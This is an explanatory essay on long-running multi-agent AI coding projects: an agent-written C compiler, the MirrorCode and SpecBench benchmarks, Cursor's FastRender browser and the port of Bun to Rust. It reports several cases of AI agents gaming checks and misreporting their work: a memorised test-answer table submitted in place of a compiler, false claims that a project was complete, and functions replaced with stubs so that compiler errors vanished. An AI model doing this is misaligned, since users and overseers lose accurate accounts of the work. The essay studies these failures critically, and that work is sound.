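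Carlini's solution relied on GCC, an established C compiler that can already build Linux. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had probably handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the fault. Halving the set of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten builds. The test program let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took further systematic elimination.

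GCC served as a reference implementation. It could produce a working version of each of the thousands of kernel files, so nobody had to write down the correct machine instructions for them. A reference implementation can supply an answer for almost any input, so it can check far more cases than a fixed list of tests.

Testing against a reference is only as strict as the comparison. Carlini's method checked whether the mixed kernel worked, so a miscompiled file could pass if its error had no effect during the check. The comparison also doesn't test whether the new code is readable, and treating the reference's behaviour as correct means treating its bugs as correct too. The C standard leaves the result of some faulty programs undefined, so two correct compilers may produce different results for them, and a useful comparison has to avoid such programs.

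### What the run delivered

The finished compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can also compile the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests. The agents had no internet access, and the code depends only on Rust's standard library.

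Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so high scores on those suites had already proved a poor guide to real use. The Opus 4.6 version went much further, but it had limitations of its own:

- x86 computers start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for this part.
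- The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video.
- The compiler cannot build every project and is not a drop-in replacement for an established one.
- With all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations off.
- Carlini considers the Rust code reasonable but well below the standard of an expert.

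He tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

The agents wrote the compiler in unattended sessions, but Carlini directed the project. Before the run, he set the goals and some of the design, including the kind of internal representation the compiler should use. While the agents worked, he watched for mistakes, added tests and built a pipeline to catch regressions. When they got stuck on Linux, he worked out why and built the comparison with GCC. The "Almost" in the headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore accurate. The $20,000 figure leaves out Carlini's time, so it understates what the compiler cost.

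Carlini warned against reading too much into the tests. He used to break into software professionally to find its weaknesses, and he wrote that he worried about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

### What random programs revealed

The compiler, soon known as CCC (Claude's C Compiler), did much worse on programs the agents had not seen. According to computer scientist John Regehr (2026), results posted on GitHub showed that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. His research group created both fuzzers.

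The two fuzzers generate random C programs but use different methods to check whether a compiler handled them correctly. Csmith does not compute the correct output of its programs, so a tester compiles each one with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compares the results. YARPGen tracks values as it generates a program, so it can predict the correct output without a second compiler.

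A compiler can pass 99% of the tests in its test suites and still miscompile 14% of random programs. Suppose CCC got one operation in a thousand wrong. A short test with ten operations would then pass 99% of the time, while a random program with 150 operations would go wrong about 14% of the time. Real bugs are not spread this evenly, but large programs combine features in more ways than short tests do. The agents had also spent two weeks fixing failures in the test suites and no time on the fuzzers' programs.

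*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, measures this kind of gap across 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests of each separate feature while they work, and hidden tests then combine the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests might select, group and join data separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the difference between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler. *SpecBench* calls the difference a "reward hacking gap", although an honest failure to make two features work together would widen it too.

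Even compilers that people write with great care miscompile some programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes how Yang, Chen, Regehr and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CCC stood out for how often it failed and how basic its mistakes were.

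### Eleven repairs and 400,000 clean tests

Regehr wanted to know how far CCC was from being correct. He ran YARPGen in a loop, and each time it found a miscompilation, he used another program to cut the failing example down to a few lines. One shortened example was ten lines long and divided 3,357,492,005 by 3. He gave each one to Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. Codex could compare CCC with GCC and with LLVM, another established compiler system, but Regehr gave it no advice about the repairs.

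After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight and found no miscompilations in about 200,000 tests. Csmith then ran about as many and found none either.

The Csmith result is the more informative of the two. All 11 fixes came from programs generated by YARPGen, so Csmith was a partly independent check. If Codex had only patched the failing examples, Csmith would probably still have found miscompilations, as it had in about one program in seven before the repairs. Csmith found no failures in 200,000 tests, so the true failure rate is very likely below about 1 in 67,000 for the kind of program it generates.

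That last condition matters because Csmith itself once stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, and other methods then found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a fuzzer stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler, not because no bugs are left. For example, fuzzers often wrap arithmetic in extra checks to avoid undefined results, and those checks can prevent some of the compiler's optimisations from running.

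The fuzzers write valid programs and check the results, so they miss other kinds of faults. They don't test whether CCC rejects invalid programs or gives useful error messages, whether it can build a large project, how fast its output runs, or whether anybody could maintain its code. Regehr is sure that CCC has more bugs that the fuzzers can't find.

The bugs they did find were unusually simple. In Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 involve the size of a whole number or whether it can be negative. One bug came from an assumption that large unsigned 32-bit numbers fit in the signed 32-bit range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. The number in Regehr's ten-line example is above that limit, and its 32 bits become −937,475,291 when read as a signed number. Regehr compares these bugs to the mistakes of someone who wrote a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever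 found one like them in GCC.

At least six of the 11 were in code meant to make the compiled programs faster. The programs CCC compiled still ran slower than those GCC compiled without optimisation, so this code added risk for little benefit.

The repairs are an example of using a model's output without reading it. Regehr is not a Rust programmer, and he wrote that he did not care to try to understand the compiler. He could say that the fixes seemed to work, but not whether they were good in any other sense. He did contribute judgement elsewhere. He once gave Codex a badly reduced example whose correct result was undefined, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix it. Regehr noticed and threw away the work, which someone who knew less about C might have kept.

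### A design shaped by its tests

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code. He now runs Modular, a company that builds AI software and uses AI coding tools. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls CCC a milestone and compares it to a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major commit already had the basic structure, clear divisions between the parts, and design documents that impressed him.

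He was more critical of the choices within that structure. Several suggested to him that the agents had aimed at passing tests rather than building the general mechanisms a human would. He expected CCC to do poorly beyond its test suite and thought the public list of bugs confirmed this.

In Carlini's account, the goal was a compiler that could build Linux, and on x86 the agents met it by calling GCC for the 16-bit part, which he describes as cheating. The compiler would still pass a test that checks only whether Linux starts. Relying on GCC in this way can be reasonable, but the compiler's users need to know about it.

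Regehr's result is some evidence against the strongest version of Lattner's criticism. Regehr points out that CCC's design could have been so specialised for its original tests that it could never handle C in general. If it had been, 11 small repairs would not have made the compiler pass 400,000 random programs. But the fuzzers use only part of C, and real projects also depend on unusual features and extensions. CCC probably had a sound enough core for ordinary arithmetic and control flow, but much weaker support for whatever the tests had left out.

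Lattner and Carlini also describe the work's originality differently. Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the programmers have not seen the code they are imitating. Lattner says that GCC and LLVM were clearly in the model's training data and that the model effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. Other people had found standard files and utility code that closely resembled existing versions. Lattner does not object to learning from earlier compilers, which he did himself when he built Clang, but he saw nothing new in the design.

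The project is limited evidence about other long runs, because a C compiler has decades of public examples, an established way to divide the work, and a correct program to compare with at every stage. A company's internal software may have none of these, so a model that does well on a compiler could do much worse on it, even if the program is shorter.

### MirrorCode and the rebuilding of whole programs

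A single compiler can't show how often such projects succeed. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, models attempt a similar task with 25 programs, rebuilding each one without seeing its source code. The programs include small Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for biology and cryptography. Epoch AI believes the most complex ones would take a human engineer months to rebuild without AI.

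The agent receives the program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original program on any input, as often as it likes, and observe the output, but it cannot open the program to see how it works. The original therefore serves as a reference implementation. The agent can also check its work against the visible tests before submitting a solution.

Epoch AI scores a solution on hundreds or thousands of tests, and each output must match the original's exactly. The agent never sees some of the tests (34% on average), so it cannot succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. A task counts as solved only if the solution passes every test.

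The setup also blocks more direct forms of cheating. The agent has no internet access, and scoring takes place on a separate system that does not contain the original program, so a solution that secretly passes its inputs to the original would fail. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat by any means they could find, none succeeded against the current setup. *ProgramBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, has written rules against these shortcuts, including one against submitting a copy of the original program.

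Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate when MirrorCode launched in June 2026, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports rates of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models that failed to solve a task still typically passed at least 90% of its tests, so a high pass rate did not mean that a program was finished.

Results look better when one success among many attempts is enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and no run of the other four did. The hardest was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model led the ranking, but these figures come from Epoch AI and METR.

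For someone who wants to use the output, the average success rate is more useful than the count of 17. The count means that at least one run produced a perfect version, which the hidden tests identified. A user who has only the visible tests might choose a different version that passes all of those but fails elsewhere. That user's chances are closer to the average success rate, although discarding runs that fail the visible tests should improve them.

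The best-known result is a rebuild of gotree, a tool of about 16,000 lines of code that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that the job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI therefore calls the rebuild near-perfect, though it does not meet the benchmark's standard for a solved task.

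The same looser use of "success" may explain a disagreement about the largest programs. Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the tasks in the largest category. Both could be true if the pkl rebuild, like the gotree rebuild, fell just short of 100%.

Memorisation is a concern here too, because the programs are open source and their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI tested for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the results, although Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

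MirrorCode also measures only behaviour, so a rebuilt program could match every output and still be slow or impossible to maintain. But exact comparison with the original is a stricter test than most software projects have. A port of an existing program, such as Bun's move from Zig to Rust, can start with a stronger test suite, but new software usually has no original to compare with.

### Whether larger budgets helped

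MirrorCode allows far more computing than most coding benchmarks, which often limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. In the paper, an attempt at a small or medium program could use up to a billion tokens, with no time limit. The public leaderboard now allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, almost five times as many tokens as the 16 agents used for the entire C compiler.

Some extra budget was clearly necessary, since Opus 4.7 could not have rebuilt gotree for $10 if the work cost $251. But the published scores don't show what effect the increase from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens had. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses two programming languages for each target, while the paper used up to six. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

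A large budget was not enough to solve the hardest tasks. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and it failed if The Decoder is right that no model solved any of the largest tasks. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would now stop such a run less than halfway through, whatever its token budget.

A better model can also make a task cheaper. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work a run does.

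The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has clearer evidence about token budgets, but from cybersecurity tasks. It found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If MirrorCode followed that pattern, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens would bring a little over three such gains, each requiring twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI cautions that its samples were small and that some models make better use of a large budget than others. Larger budgets may also help less with programming than with cyberattacks, since an agent that has misunderstood an obscure feature can spend many more tokens without ever trying the input that would expose the mistake.

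## A web browser written by hundreds of agents

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, announced that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser, later known as FastRender, and had written more than a million lines of code. The browser project had weaker checks than the C compiler project. Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer who ran the experiment, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it used trillions of tokens, compared with about 2 billion for the compiler.

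A browser reads a page's HTML, applies its CSS styling rules, works out where everything goes, draws the result and runs the page's JavaScript, code that can change the page while someone uses it. Public standards describe all of this in detail. Lin told Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, that he chose a browser because it was ambitious, well specified and easy to judge by eye. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that the agents had copies of the standards in their repository, and that the Rust compiler caught many mistakes before the program could run. The models also compared screenshots of rendered pages with reference images. But a page can look right in a screenshot even if much of the code behind it is wrong, and Cursor published no score on the standard conformance tests for browsers.

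Lin never meant people to use the browser. He wanted a task big enough to show how a harness for many agents behaves.

### From one agent to a tree of planners

The work began in November 2025 with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine without JavaScript, then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, reported success long before the work was finished, and got stuck on difficult details. Lin next had an agent divide the job into parallel tasks and manually started an agent on each. This sped up the work, but the results were not much better. The agents could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

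GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the harness could build a simple browser without JavaScript. One agent would have taken far too long to build a complete engine, so Lin started designing for many agents.

In the first of these designs, all agents were equal. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded it. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock for too long, some failed to release it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three would have, because most of them were waiting for the lock. The 16 agents that worked on the C compiler had avoided this wait by using a separate lock for each task.

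Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. That reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for anything large, so they all made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

The next design separated the roles. A planner wrote down the approach and the expected results, an executor was responsible for carrying out the plan, and workers did the tasks the executor assigned. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also fixed at the start of each round, so an agent that had gone in the wrong direction often continued that way until the next round.

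To make the system more flexible, Lin dropped the separate planner and had one executor plan continuously while handing out work. He also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at completing their instructions. The executor then went to sleep at random, stopped running agents, did the work itself, failed to merge what workers had finished and claimed the project was complete. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs at once, from research and planning to code review and merging.

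The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It creates tasks, and it can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same in turn. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and knows nothing about the rest of the system. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report of what it did, including any concerns or departures from the plan. The planner can then change course without waiting for the other workers. (In Lin's first announcement a judge still ended each cycle, while his later account has none in the final design.)

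About 2,000 agents ran at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. The week-long run made 10 million tool calls and reached about 1,000 commits an hour. The repository held nearly 30,000 commits in total, so if it kept every commit, the run averaged fewer than 180 an hour over the week.

Lin could stop a run, but nobody could steer it once it had started, so the week itself was strictly unattended. Between runs, however, he studied the logs and rewrote the instructions. Agents told to implement the standards had worked at length on features that few pages use. They neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it and the harness enforced time limits. Planners created only a few tasks when asked for "many tasks", but became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

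### Accepting a steady rate of errors

An earlier version of the harness had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the work and merged it. Hundreds of workers had to go through this one agent, which soon became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it. He found that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, and most commits had none because the planners kept the tasks separate.

He also dropped the requirement that every commit be correct. Under that rule, a typing error or a changed function name could stop the whole system. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same fault and get in each other's way. Without it, an agent could leave a small error for another to fix, usually within a few commits. Lin says the errors did not accumulate and their rate stayed small and constant. He considers this a good trade for the extra speed, as long as an agent regularly takes a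 snapshot of the code and repairs it before release.

A program with a constant error rate may still almost never compile. The average number of errors present is the number introduced per hour times the hours each one lasts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that agents make 1,000 commits an hour and 1% of them break the build. If each break lasts six minutes, one is present on average, and if breaks are independent, the code compiles about 37% of the time. If each lasts half an hour, five are present on average and the code compiles less than 1% of the time. Neither case gets worse as the run goes on. Anyone who wants to use the result therefore needs the repaired snapshot.

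Lin's argument also works best for errors that get detected. The compiler reports a misspelled function name to every agent that tries to build the program, so one of them will probably fix it soon. The compiler doesn't report a misread standard or a poor overall design, and other agents may build on such a mistake for days. Lin gives no counts of either kind of error, so outsiders cannot check how steady the error rate was.

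Cursor was more cautious with code it might use itself. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's own codebase from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

### What happened when other people built it

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave the experiment most of its publicity. His post describing a browser that "kind of works" after a week without human intervention drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). In posts quoted in The Hans India's *AI Builds a Web Browser in a Week*, Truell claimed the browser had more than 3 million lines of code, a rendering engine written from scratch and a custom JavaScript engine. He also called it "very very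 far from production software".

The figure of 3 million lines depends on what one counts. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, gives 3.16 million lines in Rust files, including third-party code, test files and generated documentation. Cursor's chief operating officer later cited 1.3 million.

On 16 January, two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the public code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The programmer checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not provided build instructions or identified a working version. The programmer argued that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page before anyone presents it as a success.

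The failed build is solid evidence about the code Cursor had published. The search through earlier commits is weaker evidence for the critic's conclusion that the project had seemingly never compiled. The agents would have made 100 commits in six minutes at their peak rate, or in about half an hour at 180 an hour. A project with a steady stream of small errors could easily fail to compile throughout that time and compile at some other point.

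Lin replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the name wilsonzlin. He wrote that the harness could leave the repository incomplete for a while but did converge, and that he had now merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. In another thread, he acknowledged "some build errors" and said that the failing automated check had not been a standard one.

Willison (2026) followed the new build instructions and got a working browser window. His note *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, on Lin's post of the same name, describes the pages as legible and mostly correct. Google's home page had badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them, and the browser's tab had a garbled name. On Willison's blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He was impressed, and surprised that something so capable had arrived so early.

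Willison later disputed the critic's account, writing on Hacker News that the project could be built the whole time and that only the automated builds on GitHub had failed. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 34 compiler errors or with Lin's acknowledgement. Perhaps each worker's copy compiled while the combined code did not.

Nobody outside Cursor seems to know who repaired the build. One reader asked Lin whether an agent had done it alone, an agent had done it under his direction, or a person had done it, but Lin's replies don't settle the question. Another reader found a commit by Cursor's agent among the fixes, and the critic pointed out that the fixes came from several user names. A third reader said some of the names could have an innocent explanation, because git makes one up from the machine's settings if nobody has configured it. Willison's successful test was of the repaired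 browser, so it doesn't show what the agents had delivered by themselves.

### How much of it was new

Some readers dismissed FastRender as a few existing components glued together. It did use parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and a library called Taffy for two of the main ways to arrange items on a page. It also included QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, although the agents were developing their own. Lin told Willison that an agent had added QuickJS temporarily so that it could keep working while other agents developed the new engine.

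Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and said he had begun removing them. He proposed that a browser built "from scratch" may use libraries that other major browsers also use, such as those for drawing text or reading image files. He rejected the claim that the agents had merely connected dependencies, and listed parts they were developing, such as page layout, painting and text handling. Willison's test supports his denial, because an existing engine would not have made such obvious drawing mistakes.

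The JavaScript engine is a weaker example. Lin explained that its code was in a copy of his own earlier JavaScript parser project, so that part did not start from scratch. An agent had also disabled JavaScript while the engine was unfinished, and in Lin's demonstration the browser loaded Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub with JavaScript off.

Lin blames the unwanted dependencies on his instructions, which had not mentioned them. He reports that a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem. He also blames gaps in his instructions for the architecture of the first simple version, which could not grow into a full browser. His explanation of the dependencies is convincing because changing the instructions changed the result. But the explanation is too easy to apply generally, since almost any bad decision by an agent can be blamed afterwards on a missing instruction.

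Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents had not just wired up dependencies or copied an existing browser, but he called the code a tangle and the design uniquely bad. His main example, in a Hacker News comment that gives his GitHub name, gterzian, is a document the agents wrote about when the browser should redraw a page. Under the HTML standard, which the agents had in their repository, a redraw is one more task in the browser's queue, and after each task the browser must run any short follow-up jobs that are waiting. In the agents' document, redraws are a separate step outside that sequence. Scripts that depend on the order could misbehave, but a screenshot taken with JavaScript switched off would not show the problem.

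Terzian wants human experts to decide the architecture and review the work at intervals, with agents writing variations on patterns the experts have approved. He also invited Cursor to contact him, so he has a stake in the matter, but his objection is specific enough for another browser engineer to check.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm examines, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as the same change in code that met the firm's usual target. It sells the analysis tool that produced these scores, and it did not test whether pages displayed correctly. It describes a codebase of over 3 million lines, so the scores may partly reflect third-party code.

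Such ratings assume that people will maintain the software. Cursor has some evidence that agents could maintain it instead. Lin reports that a later run split the code into many separate packages, and that the agents recovered from a badly broken state within a few days. No outsider appears to have examined that version.

### One person and one agent

FastRender's critic, annoyed by the publicity, built a browser too. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that a single Codex agent, directed by one person, wrote the browser's 20,000 lines of Rust over three days. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by Willison's count, 80 times as many.

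In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, embedding-shape writes that the browser could use no third-party Rust libraries, only libraries that come with the operating system. This rule was stricter than Cursor's. The browser also had to run on Windows, macOS and Linux's X11 display system, and support for Windows and macOS took about 6,000 of the 20,000 lines. The agent ran GPT-5.2, from the same generation of models as Cursor's, and worked from a file of requirements and a file of general instructions. The repository also contained web standards and conformance tests, but embedding-shape wrote in a reply to hedgehog that the agent did not seem to have looked at them.

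Willison also tried this browser on his blog. Everything was in the right place and the colour gradients looked good, but one image was missing, apparently because of an intermittent bug. He found the code fairly readable, and there is much less of it. At 300 lines an hour, a person could read the whole program in 67 hours, while a million lines would take more than 3,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

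The small browser is good evidence that displaying a simple page does not require thousands of agents or a million lines of code. Willison had believed that it did. He had been excited about FastRender because he saw it as the first real example of many agents achieving something that was otherwise impossible. In a reply to Imustaskforhelp, he wrote that he was still waiting for a convincing example.

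The comparison cannot show that one agent is better than many. FastRender's agents attempted much more, including a JavaScript engine, and Cursor wanted to learn about the harness rather than produce a compact program. Nobody ran both browsers through the same conformance tests. Each project is a single example, and the small browser had both fewer agents and a person steering the work, so the effects of those two differences cannot be separated. Lin's first attempt, with one agent and little guidance, failed quickly. That suggests the steering mattered, although he used a different model for that attempt. A proper test would need a single agent left alone for three days, and a large group of agents with an expert reviewing the design.

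The small browser's author chose the constraints and directed the agent for three days, so this was not an unattended run either. The result gives little evidence about whether anyone could have used the output without that attention.

### What became of FastRender

Cursor continued to work on the harness after the browser experiment. In February 2026, *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* offered long-running agents based on this research to customers on Cursor's higher-priced plans. By July, Lin described the browser in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* as a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". His team had moved on to rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation alone, which the earlier system had struggled to do. There appears to be no public account of later work on FastRender, and no sign that Cursor turned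 it into a product.

The developer Senko Rašić began another browser experiment in early October to see how a fully autonomous system behaves over time on a large project. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) shows Claude's browser, after seven weeks of work, displaying a post on X, a site that depends heavily on JavaScript. That page is harder to display than the ones in Lin's demonstration, but the evidence is a single screenshot chosen by the person who ran the experiment.

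## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Claude agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Unlike Cursor's browser, a translated program can be checked against the original and its existing tests.

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a browser, mostly on servers and developers' computers. It also installs packages, bundles source files and runs tests. People download it over 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on it.

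The main account of the port is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun and directed the port. He has worked for Anthropic since it acquired Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

### Why Bun left Zig

Programs have to release memory they no longer need. In Zig, programmers write the code for this themselves wherever it is needed. If they forget to release some memory, the program leaks it. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it can crash or corrupt data. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which releases unused memory automatically. Bun has to combine the two systems, and Sumner calls this a major source of instability. Of the 13 recently fixed bugs he lists, 10 were leaks, double releases or uses after release.

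Rust's compiler works out which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and inserts most of the instructions that release memory. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe". Bun needs these blocks to call its C and C++ components.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. They could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time, and he says his team would never have done it. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one by one.

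He chose the most literal translation possible. Each Zig file became a Rust file with the same structure, so a reviewer could compare the two side by side. Most of the tidying could wait until after the release. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. Willison saw that they could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any new implementation has to pass.

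### From a porting guide to a passing test suite

Sumner ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", a Claude Code feature in which a script hands out tasks to many agents in a loop. Before the agents wrote any Rust, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the decisions in a porting guide. A workflow then went through every field of every data structure to work out how long the memory behind it must stay valid, which Rust code often has to state and Zig code doesn't. It put the results in a table for the other agents. Agents checked the guide and the table for contradictions, and Sumner read both.

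Sumner next tried the workflow on three files, then ran it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with each other. One ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in a shared folder, another brought them back, and then a reset discarded changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid every git command except committing a specific file. He also banned slow commands, including the compiler. The disk was too small to give every agent its own copy of the project, so he made four copies and assigned 16 agents to each.

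At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the new code ran at that point. A million lines would take about 13 hours at that rate, which means much of the 11 days must have gone to other work.

The next task was to make the Rust code compile. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 packages, which Rust calls crates, to make it compile faster. Crates cannot depend on each other in a circle, and the old code was full of such circles. Once agents had moved code to break these circles, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

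That is an average of 250 errors per agent. Compiler errors are easy to divide among agents because each one comes with a file and line number, and running the compiler again shows whether it is gone. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler once, sorted the errors by file and gave them to agents to fix.

Once the program compiled, it crashed when run with the command to print its version number. Agents fixed that, worked through Bun's other commands, and then started on the tests in batches of about 100 files. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

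The last stage used Bun's continuous integration system, which builds and tests each version on several operating systems. Two days after the first attempt, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux another day and a half later, and subsequently on macOS and Windows. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main codebase on 14 May.

michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, counted 1,009,257 added lines. The same analysis, itself the work of AI agents, found 49 commits in the main line of development that undid earlier ones.

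Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of cached input and 690 million tokens of output. At Claude Fable 5's list prices, which match those of GPT-6 Astra, these cost $59,000, $72,000 and $34,500. The total matches Sumner's figure of around $165,000. Output accounted for about a fifth of it, and without caching the total would have exceeded $800,000. Sumner's figure excludes his time and all the work after the merge.

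### One writer, two reviewers and a fixer

Models reviewed every line before an agent committed it. One agent wrote the code. Two others, each with its own context window, looked for bugs and reasons the code would not work. A fourth applied their corrections. During the translation, the reviewers compared each Rust file with its Zig original and checked that it followed the porting guide.

Sumner separated writing from reviewing because an agent that has written some code tends to favour accepting it. Anthropic's earlier experiments had shown that a separate reviewer can also be too lenient, so Sumner gave his reviewers the sole task of finding faults.

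The agents' worst behavior was replacing functions that had compiler errors with stubs, which are placeholders that do little or nothing. They did this when asked to get all the crates to compile. The compiler accepts stubs, so the errors disappeared without being fixed. The agents also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds.

Sumner added a rule telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, rather than repair the stubs by hand himself. He writes that both habits stopped within a few hours. In general, when he found a fault, he tried to change the process that had produced it, because the process would otherwise repeat it in hundreds of other files.

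At least one placeholder remained in the Rust version. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks, and the Zig version held 2,048 names per block. An agent set the number to 64 in the port, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but nobody replaced it. This lowered Bun's limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded it.

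Two reviewers that run on the same model are also likely to overlook the same things. As a made-up example, suppose the writers make 900 ordinary mistakes and 100 that look correct unless the reader knows a subtle difference between the languages. Each reviewer misses 20% of the ordinary mistakes and 90% of the subtle ones. One reviewer would leave 180 ordinary mistakes and 90 subtle ones. A second reviewer, missing mistakes independently of the first, would reduce these to 36 and 81. Subtle mistakes would then make up 69% of those left, and a third reviewer of the same sort would not help much.

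The known faults in the port fit this pattern. Sumner reports that most of them came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

### What Sumner did himself

Sumner supervised the run for most of the 11 days and afterwards, watching the workflows, reading their output for problems and telling Claude how to change the loops. He compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. Before the merge, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried a number of commands by hand.

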